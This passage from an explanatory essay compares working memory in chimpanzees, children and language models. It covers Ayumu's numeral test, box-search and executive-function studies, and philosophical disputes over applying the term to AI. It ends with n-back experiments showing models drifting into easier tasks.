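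To compare the chimpanzees with people, Inoue and Matsuzawa controlled how long the numerals stayed visible. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares replaced them. The shortest exposure is too brief for the eyes to scan the screen. A random guess at the order would be right once in 120 trials on average. Nine university students became less accurate as the exposure got shorter, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai, who scored below the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and he was still right about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds. He did significantly better than the students at both shorter exposures.

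Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an "extraordinary working memory capability" for numerals, better than that of adult humans. They compared it to *eidetic imagery*, the ability to retain a detailed image of a complex scene, which is more common in children than in adults.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. According to Cogsci.nl, which cites the supplementary data, he practised in four sessions a day, five or six days a week. In the test itself, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials and each student had one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, who came to match Ayumu's accuracy. In a later experiment, two university students substantially outperformed him after enough practice.

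Inoue and Matsuzawa had reported that Ayumu's accuracy was stable from his first session with the timed exposures. This rules out that he learned the skill during the test, but he may have learned it in earlier training on a similar task without the time limit. The replies involve only four people, far too few to estimate how well people do on average, but enough to refute the claim that adults cannot do what Ayumu did. They don't show that trained people and chimpanzees solve the task in the same way.

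*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* describes a later experiment with larger numerals, in which the animals also did worse with longer sequences when nothing covered the numerals. Part of their difficulty was therefore in putting numbers such as 5, 8, 12, 14 and 19 in order. Like practice, this auxiliary demand of the memory test affected the scores. To estimate the contribution of memory, an experimenter has to compare scores with the numerals covered and uncovered.

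A fair comparison between species therefore requires similar training as well as identical equipment. Similar training is harder to arrange for a person and a language model, because the model's training may have included descriptions and worked examples of the test.

### Looking for characteristic limits and errors

An equally well-trained chimpanzee and student could both score 79% on a test by using different processes. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues describe this as a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, because several cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. In an earlier talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) complained that a century of "success-testing", in which researchers ask only whether an animal can solve a problem, had produced much debate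 and little progress.

Taylor and his co-authors propose *signature testing* instead, in which researchers look mainly for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular process produces. For working memory, people's patterns include a limit of a few items and lower accuracy when similar material competes with what they are trying to remember. An animal that relied on familiarity or posture might score as well on an easy test as one that used working memory, but the two should fail under different conditions.

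In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction* (2019), Völter, Mundry and colleagues looked for such signatures in 13 zoo chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee watched the experimenter put food into each of several small opaque boxes. The chimpanzee then chose one box at a time by pointing. After each choice, the experimenter put the empty box back among the others and hid them all behind a screen for 15 seconds. To get all the food within the allowed number of choices, the chimpanzee had to avoid the boxes it had already emptied, and that list grew with every choice. In a delayed response task, by contrast, the animal can rely on a single memory until the end of the trial.

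The experimenters started with two boxes and added more as a chimpanzee succeeded, up to six at first and ten in a retest nine to ten months later. They also varied the cues. In one condition the boxes looked alike, so only their positions distinguished them. In another the boxes looked different, but the experimenter rearranged them between choices. The chimpanzees did worse in both conditions than when they could use both appearance and position.

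In the supplement to their study, Völter and colleagues analyzed the errors of nine chimpanzees. A chimpanzee was more likely to return to an empty box if it had made more choices since emptying it. In the initial test, errors also became more likely the longer the animal had stayed away from the platform during the wait. Random searching would produce neither pattern. The chimpanzees also made far fewer errors with boxes at the ends of the row than with those in the middle, so their performance depended on the layout as well as on how much they had to remember.

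To estimate capacity, the researchers compared each animal in the retest with simulations of different memory sizes. With four boxes, for example, a searcher with no memory, choosing at random, would empty all four without a repeat in about 9% of trials. One that avoided its last choice, and otherwise chose at random, would succeed in 22%, and one that avoided its last two choices in 50%. An animal that does significantly better than the simulation for a given memory size probably has a larger memory than that.

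Kofi, the best performer, did better than a simulated memory of seven choices when searching ten boxes. In his eight trials at that level, he made no repeat visits in four and one in each of the others. Sandra did better than a memory of four choices, and Lome better than a memory of two. Four others beat a memory of one, and the remaining two beat only chance. News reports that the best animals remembered "at least four items" were accurate, but only two of the nine chimpanzees showed this. These figures are lower bounds, because an animal may remember more than a short series of trials can show.

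Searching in a regular pattern could have greatly reduced how much the animals had to remember. Someone who always works from left to right has to remember only the last box, and people usually do something like this. The researchers therefore checked the order in which the animals chose boxes. When the boxes looked alike, animals that more often moved to a neighbouring box were more accurate. This correlation was absent when the boxes looked different and stayed in place, which was the condition used to estimate capacity. Kofi tended to finish with the end boxes, but in his last two perfect trials with ten boxes, he did not visit any box at the same point in both trials.

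In a second experiment, eight chimpanzees searched a set of boxes on one platform while also dealing with a second platform. The second platform held boxes that looked different from the first set, boxes identical to the first set, or only food. The odds of success on the first platform were about a fifth as high with identical boxes as with different ones, although with so few animals the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a twentieth to a half. Food alone was no more disruptive than the different boxes. If any distraction were enough to spoil performance, food should have done more harm. This suggests that the chimpanzees were confusing similar memories.

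Other chimpanzees show a similar weakness. Martin-Ordas, Atencia and Fernandez-Navarro (2020), in *Forgetting in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, showed chimpanzees the location of one reward and then gave them a second location to remember. The second location impaired their memory of the first. Whether they learned it soon after the first or shortly before they searched made no significant difference.

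Despite agreement on the signature, it is still unclear how much chimpanzees can hold in working memory. In *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, for The Conversation, Völter wrote that they performed at the level of seven-year-old children. The paper's own conclusion, which the Guernsey Press quoted in *Chimps 'recall where food is hidden, indicating similarity with humans'* (2019), included the caution that the comparison may be unreliable because people use search strategies that reduce the memory load.

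Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the same search experiment and the numeral experiments and concluded that both fit a capacity of two items, plus or minus one. They compared chimpanzees with children of four or five. Read first proposed this figure in 2008, based on how wild chimpanzees crack nuts. Cowan's figure of about four items for people may be a fairer comparison than Miller's seven, because it excludes rehearsal and chimpanzees have no words to rehearse.

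### Nine tasks for chimpanzees and children

All of this evidence comes from a few kinds of task. If chimpanzees have a general working memory, those who do well in one test of it should tend to do well in others. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (Völter, Reindl and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 55 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries and 185 Scottish children, mostly aged three to five. *Executive functions* are the abilities people use to control their behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The researchers devised three tasks for each of three executive functions: working memory, inhibition (overriding a strong impulse) and shifting (redirecting attention when a different feature becomes relevant). None of the tasks required language.

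In the inhibition tasks, for example, participants had to ignore a visible reward that they couldn't reach and choose an opaque container instead. In the working memory tasks, they had to remember where rewards were while a second task interfered. The researchers checked that each task produced the expected signature before using it to compare individuals. Mean performance in the memory tasks was as follows:

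| Memory task | Children, no second task | Children, second task | Chimpanzees, no second task | Chimpanzees, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward in four boxes | 85% | 56% | 60% | 38% |
| One reward in a 4 × 4 grid | 94% | 77% | 63% | 65% |
| Four rewards in four cups (updating) | 88% | 74% | 59% | 51% |

The second task reduced performance in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, chimpanzees did about equally well on the grid task with or without the second task, so the grid task may not have measured the same thing in chimpanzees as in children.

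The researchers then analysed the correlations between scores on the nine tasks using *factor analysis*, a method that tries to explain many correlations by a smaller number of unobserved abilities, or factors. If working memory, inhibition and shifting are three separate abilities, scores on the three tasks for each ability should correlate strongly with each other and weakly with scores on the other six. If a single ability underlies performance on all nine tasks, the correlations should all be about equally strong. Two-factor models predict a pattern between these two.

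The correlations were low to moderate in both species, and some significant ones were between tasks meant to measure different abilities. The three working memory tasks did not fit a single shared factor better than a baseline that treated each task as separate, and neither did the inhibition tasks or the shifting tasks. With so few substantial correlations, the models could not differ much in how well they fit the data. For the children, a one-factor model, a three-factor model and one of the two-factor models all fit better than the baseline, but none fit reliably better than the others. For the chimpanzees, no model fit better than the baseline.

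A more exploratory analysis suggested one common factor in each species, but it accounted for only 16% of the variation in the children's scores and 19% in the chimpanzees'. In the chimpanzees, the factor combined shifting with working memory, but the analysis included only one of the three working memory tasks because the data from the other two were unsuitable for the method. One task is not enough to draw conclusions about chimpanzee working memory.

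Small samples are part of the explanation. With 55 animals, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant. Völter and colleagues cite a recommendation of nearly 250 participants for stable correlations, and more for complex factor models. They had to stop testing children early because of the pandemic, and only 95 children had usable scores on all nine tasks.

Unreliable scores also hide real relationships. The correlation one can expect to observe between two tests is roughly

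observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test ranks individuals in the same order every time. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 but each test has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.3. The inhibition tasks that the chimpanzees took twice had only moderate correlations between sessions.

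Völter and colleagues also seriously consider the possibility that these abilities are not separate capacities in young children or chimpanzees. They note that studies of adults tend to find separable abilities, but often use very similar tasks that share demands such as reading or handling numbers, which may make the abilities easier to detect. Their own tasks differed as much as possible in everything except the ability being tested. This makes any agreement between tasks more convincing, but it also gives each task more peculiarities of its own.

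The disagreement among the chimpanzees' test scores does not show that they lack working memory. The children's scores did not yield a clear structure either, and few psychologists would conclude that preschoolers have no working memory. But the disagreement limits what a single good test can establish. The updating task with the cups, for instance, had high retest reliability in chimpanzees, and their performance dropped under interference as expected, yet the researchers had to leave it and one other memory task out of the chimpanzees' exploratory analysis.

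## First decide which claim is being made

When Völter and colleagues wrote about limits on chimpanzees' working memory, other psychologists could work out roughly what they meant. The animal can keep only a little in its head and mixes up similar memories, presumably for much the same reasons as a person. The claim that a language model has limited working memory may be about a part of its software, how it behaves, what something inside it is for, or why it makes mistakes. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and researchers sometimes present evidence for one as though it supported another.

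### Four claims in one sentence

The least ambitious claim is a *label*. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Context windows*, calls the context window a "working memory" for the model, in quotation marks. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a model's working memory with its context window and, at a lower level, with the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to compute them again.

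A label predicts only what follows from a description of the part it names. Calling the context window "working memory", for instance, predicts that text outside the window cannot affect the answer, but not that the model will do badly at 3-back or mistake lures for matches. An experiment can refute a label only by showing that the part lacks the property that suggested the name, which seldom happens. Labels can still mislead. The largest windows in Anthropic's guide hold a million tokens, enough for several long novels, whereas Cowan estimated that people can hold about four chunks. The guide also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills up, so the model can fail to make good use of text that is inside this "working memory".

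Liang and colleagues add that models use the beginning and end of the context window more than the middle, and they compare this to a bias in human memory. This is a claim about behaviour that could turn out to be false, so it is more than a label.

A *pattern* claim is that a model's scores and errors change with test conditions as a person's do. Gong and colleagues made one in 2023 when they reported that ChatGPT's performance on the n-back task fell as n rose, much as people's does. They also suggested that working memory capacity might serve as a measure of language models' intelligence. But a drop in performance alone is weak evidence for a pattern claim, since almost any system does worse on a harder task. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) reported more similarities in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. Across a varied set of models, performance fell with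 memory load and was biased by recent items and by the statistics of the material. Models with higher working memory scores also did better on standard benchmarks, which resembles the link between working memory and general intelligence in people.

A pattern claim predicts that the resemblance will continue in conditions nobody has tried yet. A systematic difference between models and people would refute it, and the broader the claim, the easier it is to find such a difference. For example, "ChatGPT gets worse at n-back as n rises" is much harder to refute than "ChatGPT has human memory limits".

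Even a pattern claim that passes every test does not explain the pattern. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between models that describe and predict a phenomenon and models that explain it. A tide table, for example, can predict high water to the minute but doesn't explain how the moon causes tides.

A *role* claim is that something inside the model does what working memory does in people, which is to hold intermediate results and make them available for the current task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes such a claim, although it starts from a theory of conscious access and not from Baddeley and Hitch. The researchers looked in Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 (2025) for internal patterns that stand for words the model is in a position to say, and they call the collection of these patterns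 the *J-space*. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had requested, accepts that the models have a "working memory" for intermediate results within a single pass through the layers.

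The *Review* gives much the same reason as Hu and Lewis to expect such a store: a model that solves a multi-step problem in one pass has to carry the intermediate result. The role claim predicts that the store exists and also that damaging it should harm tasks that require intermediate results but not other tasks. If researchers could remove the supposed store without changing any answers, the claim would be false. Anthropic compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

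Finally, a *process* claim is that the same kind of process limits models and people. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, started from the theory that human working memory is limited by the attention needed to keep information accessible, rather than by storage. They hypothesised that a transformer's attention heads might cause its limit. Gong later compared two explanations for the errors of 15 open models released between 2019 and 2024. In one, attention weights spill over onto neighbouring letters. In the other, the model locates the right letter, but other letters then corrupt its decision. The results favoured the second explanation, which Gong likens to interference theories of human working memory.

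A process claim predicts that the limit arises at the same step in people and models, and that the same kind of change would relieve it. Evidence that it arises at different steps would refute the claim. Testing this is difficult because it requires knowledge of people as well as models. Gong acknowledges that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person retrieved the wrong item or retrieved the right one and misused it. The comparison is therefore less certain about people than about models.

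In their more cautious conclusion, Xiong and colleagues suggest that biological and artificial limits may reflect a shared computational challenge of selecting relevant information when other information interferes. Two systems can share a challenge without sharing a process, just as horses and cars both slow down on steep hills even though muscles and engines fail in different ways.

### How the claims come apart, and how they run together

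The J-space shows why it is useful to separate role from process. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that Anthropic borrowed. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they regard the finding as a landmark because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. Like the human workspace in the theory, the J-space makes information available for report and flexible reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache also list ways in which the two differ.

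The J-space can contain about 25 active concepts, while Dehaene and Naccache give three or four slots as typical for human working memory. They suspect that the figure of 25 is inflated, since several concepts may be facets of one object or scene, and a later analysis found around six coherent ideas in total. The model also differs from people in how much its performance suffers when it does two things at once. When researchers asked it to hold a concept in mind during arithmetic, it did only moderately worse. Another difference is that the brain sustains the contents of its workspace through recurrent loops, in which activity feeds back into the circuits it came from. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, although each new token it writes becomes input for the next pass.

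Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the system has a limited capacity, but that it is unclear whether its limits resemble human ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that language models have many of the functions of the human workspace but only some of its architecture. Neither conclusion establishes that a model's n-back errors have the same cause as human errors.

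Other papers move between the claims without saying so. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports a fairly precise pattern in tests of models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models retrieved the right information less often as the amount of interfering material grew. The decline was log-linear, which means that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the interference doubled.

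The paper then infers that models have a "finite, resource-like representational capacity", which is a claim about something inside them, and says that a model's resistance to interference "directly reflects its underlying working-memory capacity". The curve does not show this, because a model with no shared resource might also have increasing trouble picking the latest of many similar entries, just as a clerk with an excellent memory might pull the wrong file from a drawer of near-identical ones. To support the stronger claim, the researchers would have to show that the same resource limits tasks with different materials and demands. They found similar declines when they increased the load in other ways, which is some support, but similar curves can have different causes.

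### The case against the psychological term

If researchers have worked out, step by step, how a model does the n-back task and why it fails, a sceptic can reasonably ask what the term "working memory" still adds to the explanation.

The computational description often predicts more. From the mathematics of small transformers, Gong predicted that a two-layer model could avoid the usual decline with n if it encoded the letters' positions in a suitable way. One layer could copy the letter from n places back, and the next could compare it with the current letter. A model whose position code only favours nearby letters should fail when n is above 1, because it can't single out a particular distance. Models trained from scratch largely behaved as predicted. Those with suitable codes had a d′ of at least 4.5 at every n from 1 to 6, while those with the unsuitable code stayed below 2. Nobody could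 have derived these results from the psychological term, because theories of human memory don't cover position codes.

The term also creates false expectations. Someone who hears that a model has a limited working memory like ours would expect it to have trouble with a long shopping list. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares people and language models on a range of psychological tests, includes a test of recalling the same 16 words over several trials. People recalled 7.2 words on the first trial and improved by about 1.5 per trial. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first trial and did not improve. This makes sense if the models take the words from their input, but it would be very odd for a person with a poor memory.

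The sceptic can also point to history. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI researchers have repeatedly mistaken their artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds, and that psychology has weak theoretical foundations of its own. Terms borrowed from psychology therefore come with unsolved problems. For example, psychologists still disagree about what the n-back task measures in people, so it is also unclear what a language model's score on it measures.

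This is a much better argument than the complaint that a machine can't have a memory. People who make it accept that the models do what the experimenters report, and ask only for a justification for using the word. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes a related rule for words such as "belief" and "intention", reserving them for carefully specified functional roles rather than casual attributions. Under a similar rule for "working memory", the role claim could stand if its supporters said exactly what the store does.

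### Shevlin and Halina's advice

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) consider which psychological terms AI researchers should be wary of borrowing. Some, such as "memory" and "reinforcement", have separate technical meanings in computing that readers are unlikely to confuse with the psychological ones. Others, such as "learning", are broad enough to cover machines without much argument. Shevlin and Halina ask researchers to take particular care with *rich psychological terms*, such as "theory of mind", "perception" and "agency", which have complicated histories in cognitive science.

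Shevlin and Halina do not discuss working memory, but they list plain "memory" among the harmless words. A programmer who uses "working memory" as a label for the context window probably does little harm. But when the term refers to the capacity that psychologists study, it has the features that worried Shevlin and Halina, including a long theoretical history and a dispute about how to test for it in other species.

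Shevlin and Halina's best example is ToMnet, an AI system that learned to predict the behaviour of simple agents in a grid world. It passed a version of the false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. They say psychologists would describe ToMnet as reading behaviour rather than attributing beliefs. They consider the result important because it showed that reading behaviour is enough to pass the test. If the developers had said only that their system understood other minds, readers could have missed what was new about the result.

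Shevlin and Halina also warn that access to a machine's workings does not settle which psychological concept applies. Researchers still disagree about the processes behind many human capacities, so there may be no agreed human mechanism to compare with the machine's. A new word would sometimes be better, and they suggest one for machine vision, which can be more accurate than human vision at some tasks but make mistakes no person would make. The capacity of a model that recalls 13 words at a glance but loses track at 3-back might also need a new word.

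They also worry that words such as "agent" or "imagination" can suggest that a system has moral standing or human-level insight. They exempt "memory" from this worry, and "working memory" also seems unlikely to suggest either, so the main risk of using it is bad prediction.

### Three replies to the sceptics

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" or "just a machine" rarely say which capacity it lacks. They point out that the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured people who left descendants. The parallel shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. "Next-token predictor" is also an outdated description, because developers now usually train models further with human feedback and with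 rewards for correct answers.

In response to the objection that a model is "just a machine", Hussain and colleagues accept that someone can define cognition as a human capacity, but that definition settles the dispute without any evidence. Scientists learned a great deal by extending words such as "emotion" from people to animals, and a similar extension to machines should at least be open to investigation. Hussain and colleagues also ask that anyone who reduces a model to its training objective explain why the same reduction does not apply to people.

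These arguments work well against a slogan, but not against a sceptic who has a detailed account of the computation and can predict which questions the model will get wrong. Hussain and colleagues do not claim to answer that sceptic. They exempt research on specific deficits from their criticism and make no positive case that language models have cognition.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, criticise a more sophisticated mistake, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. A researcher finds that a model does a task as well as people do, but by a different method, and concludes that the method can't be a general solution. Millière and Rathkopf ask us to imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, somewhat different from the human one. This model can add despite the difference, because its procedure works on new sums,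 whereas a model that only looks up sums in an enormous memorised table can't.

Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they would use human capacities to guide a search rather than as a list of requirements. They also think comparisons should concern the steps of a computation, not the material that performs them. If the definition of working memory required neurons, no language model could have it, and experiments would be pointless.

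This reply defends the role claim. A store that reliably holds intermediate results could count as a working memory even if it held 25 of them and had no loops. But the reply doesn't support the process claim, which is about how the limit arises, so it isn't chauvinistic to reject "models fail for human reasons" because the reasons differ. The addition example is also about success, whereas the usual claim about working memory is about failure, and a model that is close to guessing at 4-back shows no competent strategy to defend.

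Millière and Rathkopf also recognize the opposite bias. Researchers can sometimes decode a tidy, familiar-looking feature from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does. A supporter of the role claim who has decoded a feature but hasn't tested what it does faces this problem.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dispute most directly. It sets two conditions for an argument that a mental explanation is superfluous. The rival explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

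Many popular arguments fail the competition test. We can explain why a person reaches for a glass in terms of nerve signals or thirst, and most people accept both explanations. "It's only multiplying matrices" is true of everything a transformer does, whether or not it has a working memory. Next-token prediction is also compatible with other descriptions, since a model that continues "2 + 2 =" is both predicting a token and doing a small sum. A sceptic who uses these descriptions against the model must either accept the same argument about people or explain why it applies only to machines.

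Descriptions such as "matrix multiplication" also do poorly as explanations. They are simple, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. They also fit whatever the model writes, so we can't use them to predict which problems it will get wrong. A sceptic might object that "matrix multiplication" implies that performance will collapse when someone rewords a problem, but Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial pattern matching. The prediction doesn't follow from matrix multiplication alone, because a model with a general ability also multiplies matrices.

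The reply is convincing against descriptions that fit every model and every answer, but weaker against Gong's account of the n-back task, which is specific and made risky predictions. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for this. They say only that their two conditions are harder to meet than sceptics suppose, and they accept that some debunking explanations compete. For example, a model's training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why it describes experiences of its own.

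The *specificity problem* is the difficulty of deciding how detailed a concept should be when applying it to non-humans. A very detailed definition can exclude almost any non-human, while a very loose one can include a chess computer. For working memory, one has to decide whether a capacity of about four chunks is part of the concept or only a fact about people. The same question arises for the condition that the original material be out of sight. No result can refute a claim that leaves these questions open, because its author can adjust the definition afterwards.

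*Modest inflationism* is the proposal that people may attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to language models, in a clearly stated minimal sense. It rests partly on the way ordinary people already talk about these models. That argument does not transfer well to working memory, a technical term that ordinary speakers seldom use, so the claim that a model has working memory needs support from experiments.

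### When a mechanism refutes a claim

Human working memory has a mechanism too. Baddeley and Hitch explained part of people's memory for digits by silent repetition, and psychologists made the repetition part of the theory rather than concluding that working memory was an illusion. Brain cells must carry out the rest of the process somehow. If finding a mechanism were enough to rule out a psychological term, we would have to drop every such term once we learned how the brain carries out the process it describes.

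Some mechanisms refute a psychological claim because they predict different behaviour from the claim in new conditions, and the prediction comes true. This is how Pfungst's account of head movements refuted the claim that Clever Hans could add. A model that fails at 3-back may be able to keep only two letters available, or it may have all of them available and lose count of their positions. If the experimenter numbers the letters in the prompt, the counting explanation predicts a large improvement, while the capacity explanation predicts little or none. A large improvement would therefore count against the capacity explanation.

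A psychological claim can also fail because it adds no prediction of its own. Programmers would learn just as much from Anthropic's guide to context windows without the phrase "working memory". A pattern or role claim has to add a prediction, such as that a model with high n-back scores will also do well on other tests that require it to update information. The correlation with benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues report is encouraging but ambiguous, since a larger or better-trained model may do better at most things.

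A more general description can apply to models whose inner workings differ. Gong found that larger models spread the n-back task over more attention heads, so an explanation in terms of particular heads would need rewriting for each model. But interference from other letters limited all 15 models. Tomasello and Call similarly argue that a single capacity can be preferable to a long list of rules. A sceptic can answer that interference explains the results equally well without any mention of working memory. To justify the term "working memory", its supporters must show that interference in the n-back task is related to failures on other tasks.

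In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro treats objections to how a machine succeeds as a warning sign of prejudice, though he grants that such an objection can be valid. He asks sceptics about machine intelligence to say before the results arrive what test would change their minds, and to accept the same test for people and animals. Supporters of a psychological term should likewise have to say in advance what would make them give it up.

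What researchers should give up after a new finding depends on what they claimed. A finding may remove the evidence for a claim without refuting it. If ChatGPT misunderstood the n-back instructions, as Hu and Lewis suspected it might have, its falling scores are no longer evidence of a human-like limit, but a better test could still provide that evidence.

| Finding | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
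|---|---|---|
| Text that has left the context window still affects the answer | The label "working memory" for the window | The other three claims |
| The model misunderstood the instructions | The evidence for a pattern claim, but not the claim itself | All four claims |
| Models recall 13.5 of 16 words on the first trial | A broad pattern claim about human-like memory limits | A narrow pattern claim about the n-back task |
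| Removing the supposed internal store changes no answers | A role claim about that store | A pattern claim, or a role claim about some other store |
| Every letter stays in the input throughout the test | A process claim that the model has run out of storage for letters | A process claim that it has trouble using them |
| The model locates the right letter and still misses the match | A process claim that blames imprecise attention weights | A process claim that blames interference |
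| The brain relies on recurrent loops and a single transformer pass has none | A process claim about how information stays active | Pattern and role claims |
| The model learned by predicting the next token | None of the four | All four claims |

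## Check that the model understood the task

A low score is evidence of limited memory only if the model was doing the task the experimenter intended. The dispute over ChatGPT's n-back scores is largely about whether ChatGPT was doing the intended task. The methods researchers used in that dispute would also work for other tests.

### The evidence for a limit of three

In a study posted in 2023 and published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024, Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 blocks of 24 letters each at 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. The letters came one per message, and the model had to reply "m" for a match or a dash for a non-match. Its d′ was high at 1-back, lower at 2-back and only just above 1 at 3-back. By their cut-off, GPT-3.5 had a capacity of three. They also cited several studies in which people's performance drops markedly at 3-back.

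Variations on the test gave broadly similar results. In one, the experimenters told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right. In another, they asked it to think step by step, but the prompt told it to answer before explaining, so an explanation could help only with later letters. GPT-3.5 still reached its limit at around 3-back. In a spatial version, the model had to track an X in a grid drawn with text characters. Its scores were lower, and they also fell as n rose.

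Gong and colleagues suggested that this human-like limit might come from the model's architecture, and that the underlying mechanisms might partly resemble those of human working memory. They also proposed the n-back task as a benchmark for the working memory of language models in general.

Some of Gong and colleagues' results are hard to explain as a shortage of memory. In one variant, the model had to ignore three to six symbols, such as # and %, that came with each letter. According to the statistical tests in the 2023 version, d′ was then not reliably above 1 even at 1-back, and it did not fall significantly as n rose. Gong and colleagues compared this to the effect of distracting stimuli on people, but these symbols would hardly stop a person from comparing a letter with the one just before it. Six small open models, including Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B, also failed to reach a d′ reliably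 above 1 at any n, even without the symbols. A model that fails at 1-back may not be doing the task at all, although Gong and colleagues described these six as having a very low capacity.

GPT-4, by contrast, had a d′ above 1 in all 30 of its blocks at every n. The experimenters did not test GPT-4 beyond 3-back because of the cost, so they did not find its limit.

### Which task is the model doing?

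Hu and Lewis used the same letter sequences but required the model to name the current letter and the letter n places back, then say whether they were identical or different. Suppose the letters so far in a 2-back test are K, W and T. A model that writes "T and K are different" is doing the right task, but one that writes "T and W are different" is doing 1-back, even though "different" is the correct answer. Hu and Lewis also began each test with a worked example of 24 letters, which the main version of the earlier study lacked.

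All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back, but they differed greatly after that:

| Model | Right letter at 2-back | Right letter at 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, named the letter one back instead of two back through almost all of the 2-back test. If it had answered only "same" or "different", this mistake would have looked like a severe memory limit. In a 2-back block with 8 matches and 16 non-matches, a model that does 1-back perfectly says "same" only when a letter repeats the one before it. If that happens 5% of the time for both matches and non-matches, the model scores about 65% and has a d′ of 0.

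With open models, Hu and Lewis could also measure the probability each model assigned to the answers that each rule would give. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even when given a worked 2-back example. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 1-back answers with the instructions alone, but the 2-back answers when also given the example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers with the instructions alone.

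A model that does 1-back when asked to do 2-back may still have understood the instructions. It might have found 2-back too hard and fallen back on 1-back, as a person who has lost track of a 3-back sequence might switch to an easier task. Hu and Lewis have some evidence against this explanation for the weakest model. They gave it practice sequences of only four letters and told it the correct answers after each one. In ten attempts it never got two sequences in a row right. A memory limit is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because all four letters were still in the input. The explanation is more plausible for GPT-3.5, and Hu and Lewis claim only that poor scores are due "at least in part" to trouble understanding the task and keeping to it.

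### How a model drifts into an easier task

The models in the middle of the table seem to have understood the task at first and then stopped following it. Hu and Lewis examined this in Gemma 2 27B, their representative of the middle group. At 2-back it began by naming the right letters, but about halfway through the sequence it was naming the previous letter more often. At 3-back it switched to 2-back answers much sooner.

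A model's own answers stay in its input, so early mistakes may act as examples for later answers. To test this, Hu and Lewis wrote the model's earlier answers themselves. The more 1-back answers they put in, the more the model gave afterwards, despite the instructions and the worked example. Correct answers had a weaker effect on later answers.

Drift can produce a d′ that looks like a capacity limit. A model might do 3-back perfectly for the first quarter of the letters, then switch to an easier rule that marks one letter in 20 as a match, whether or not it is a 3-back match. If the true matches are evenly spread, the model's hit rate is about 29% and its false-alarm rate about 4%, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.2. That is close to the value Gong and colleagues used to define the capacity limit, even though this model made no errors until it changed rules.

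Whether drift counts as a failure of working memory depends on the definition. Baddeley and Hitch included control as well as storage, and a person who forgets which rule to follow has a problem with control. By that definition, drift could be evidence that a model has weak control, but it would not show that the model can hold only three letters.

### What 72% accuracy is worth

Hu and Lewis went on to test Llama 3.1 70B at up to 10-back. At 10-back, 72% of its same-or-different verdicts were correct, and it named the right letter 57% of the time. The first figure says very little, because a model that always answers "different" would score

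16 non-matches ÷ 24 letters = 66.7%

Llama's 72% is only about five percentage points better than that. Naming the right letter by luck is much harder, since a random choice from the 20 consonants would be right 5% of the time.

The 57% also needs correcting, because it seems to include the first ten letters of each 10-back sequence. Those letters have nothing ten places before them, so the right answer is "none". The published percentages fit an average over all 24 letters in 50 sequences, or 1,200 answers, and 57% of these would be about 685 correct answers. At most 500 of those can be "none", which leaves at least 185 correct out of the 700 answers for which the model had to find a letter, or 26%. This is still far above 5% and good evidence that the model was attempting something like 10-back, but it may have found the right letter only about a quarter of the time.

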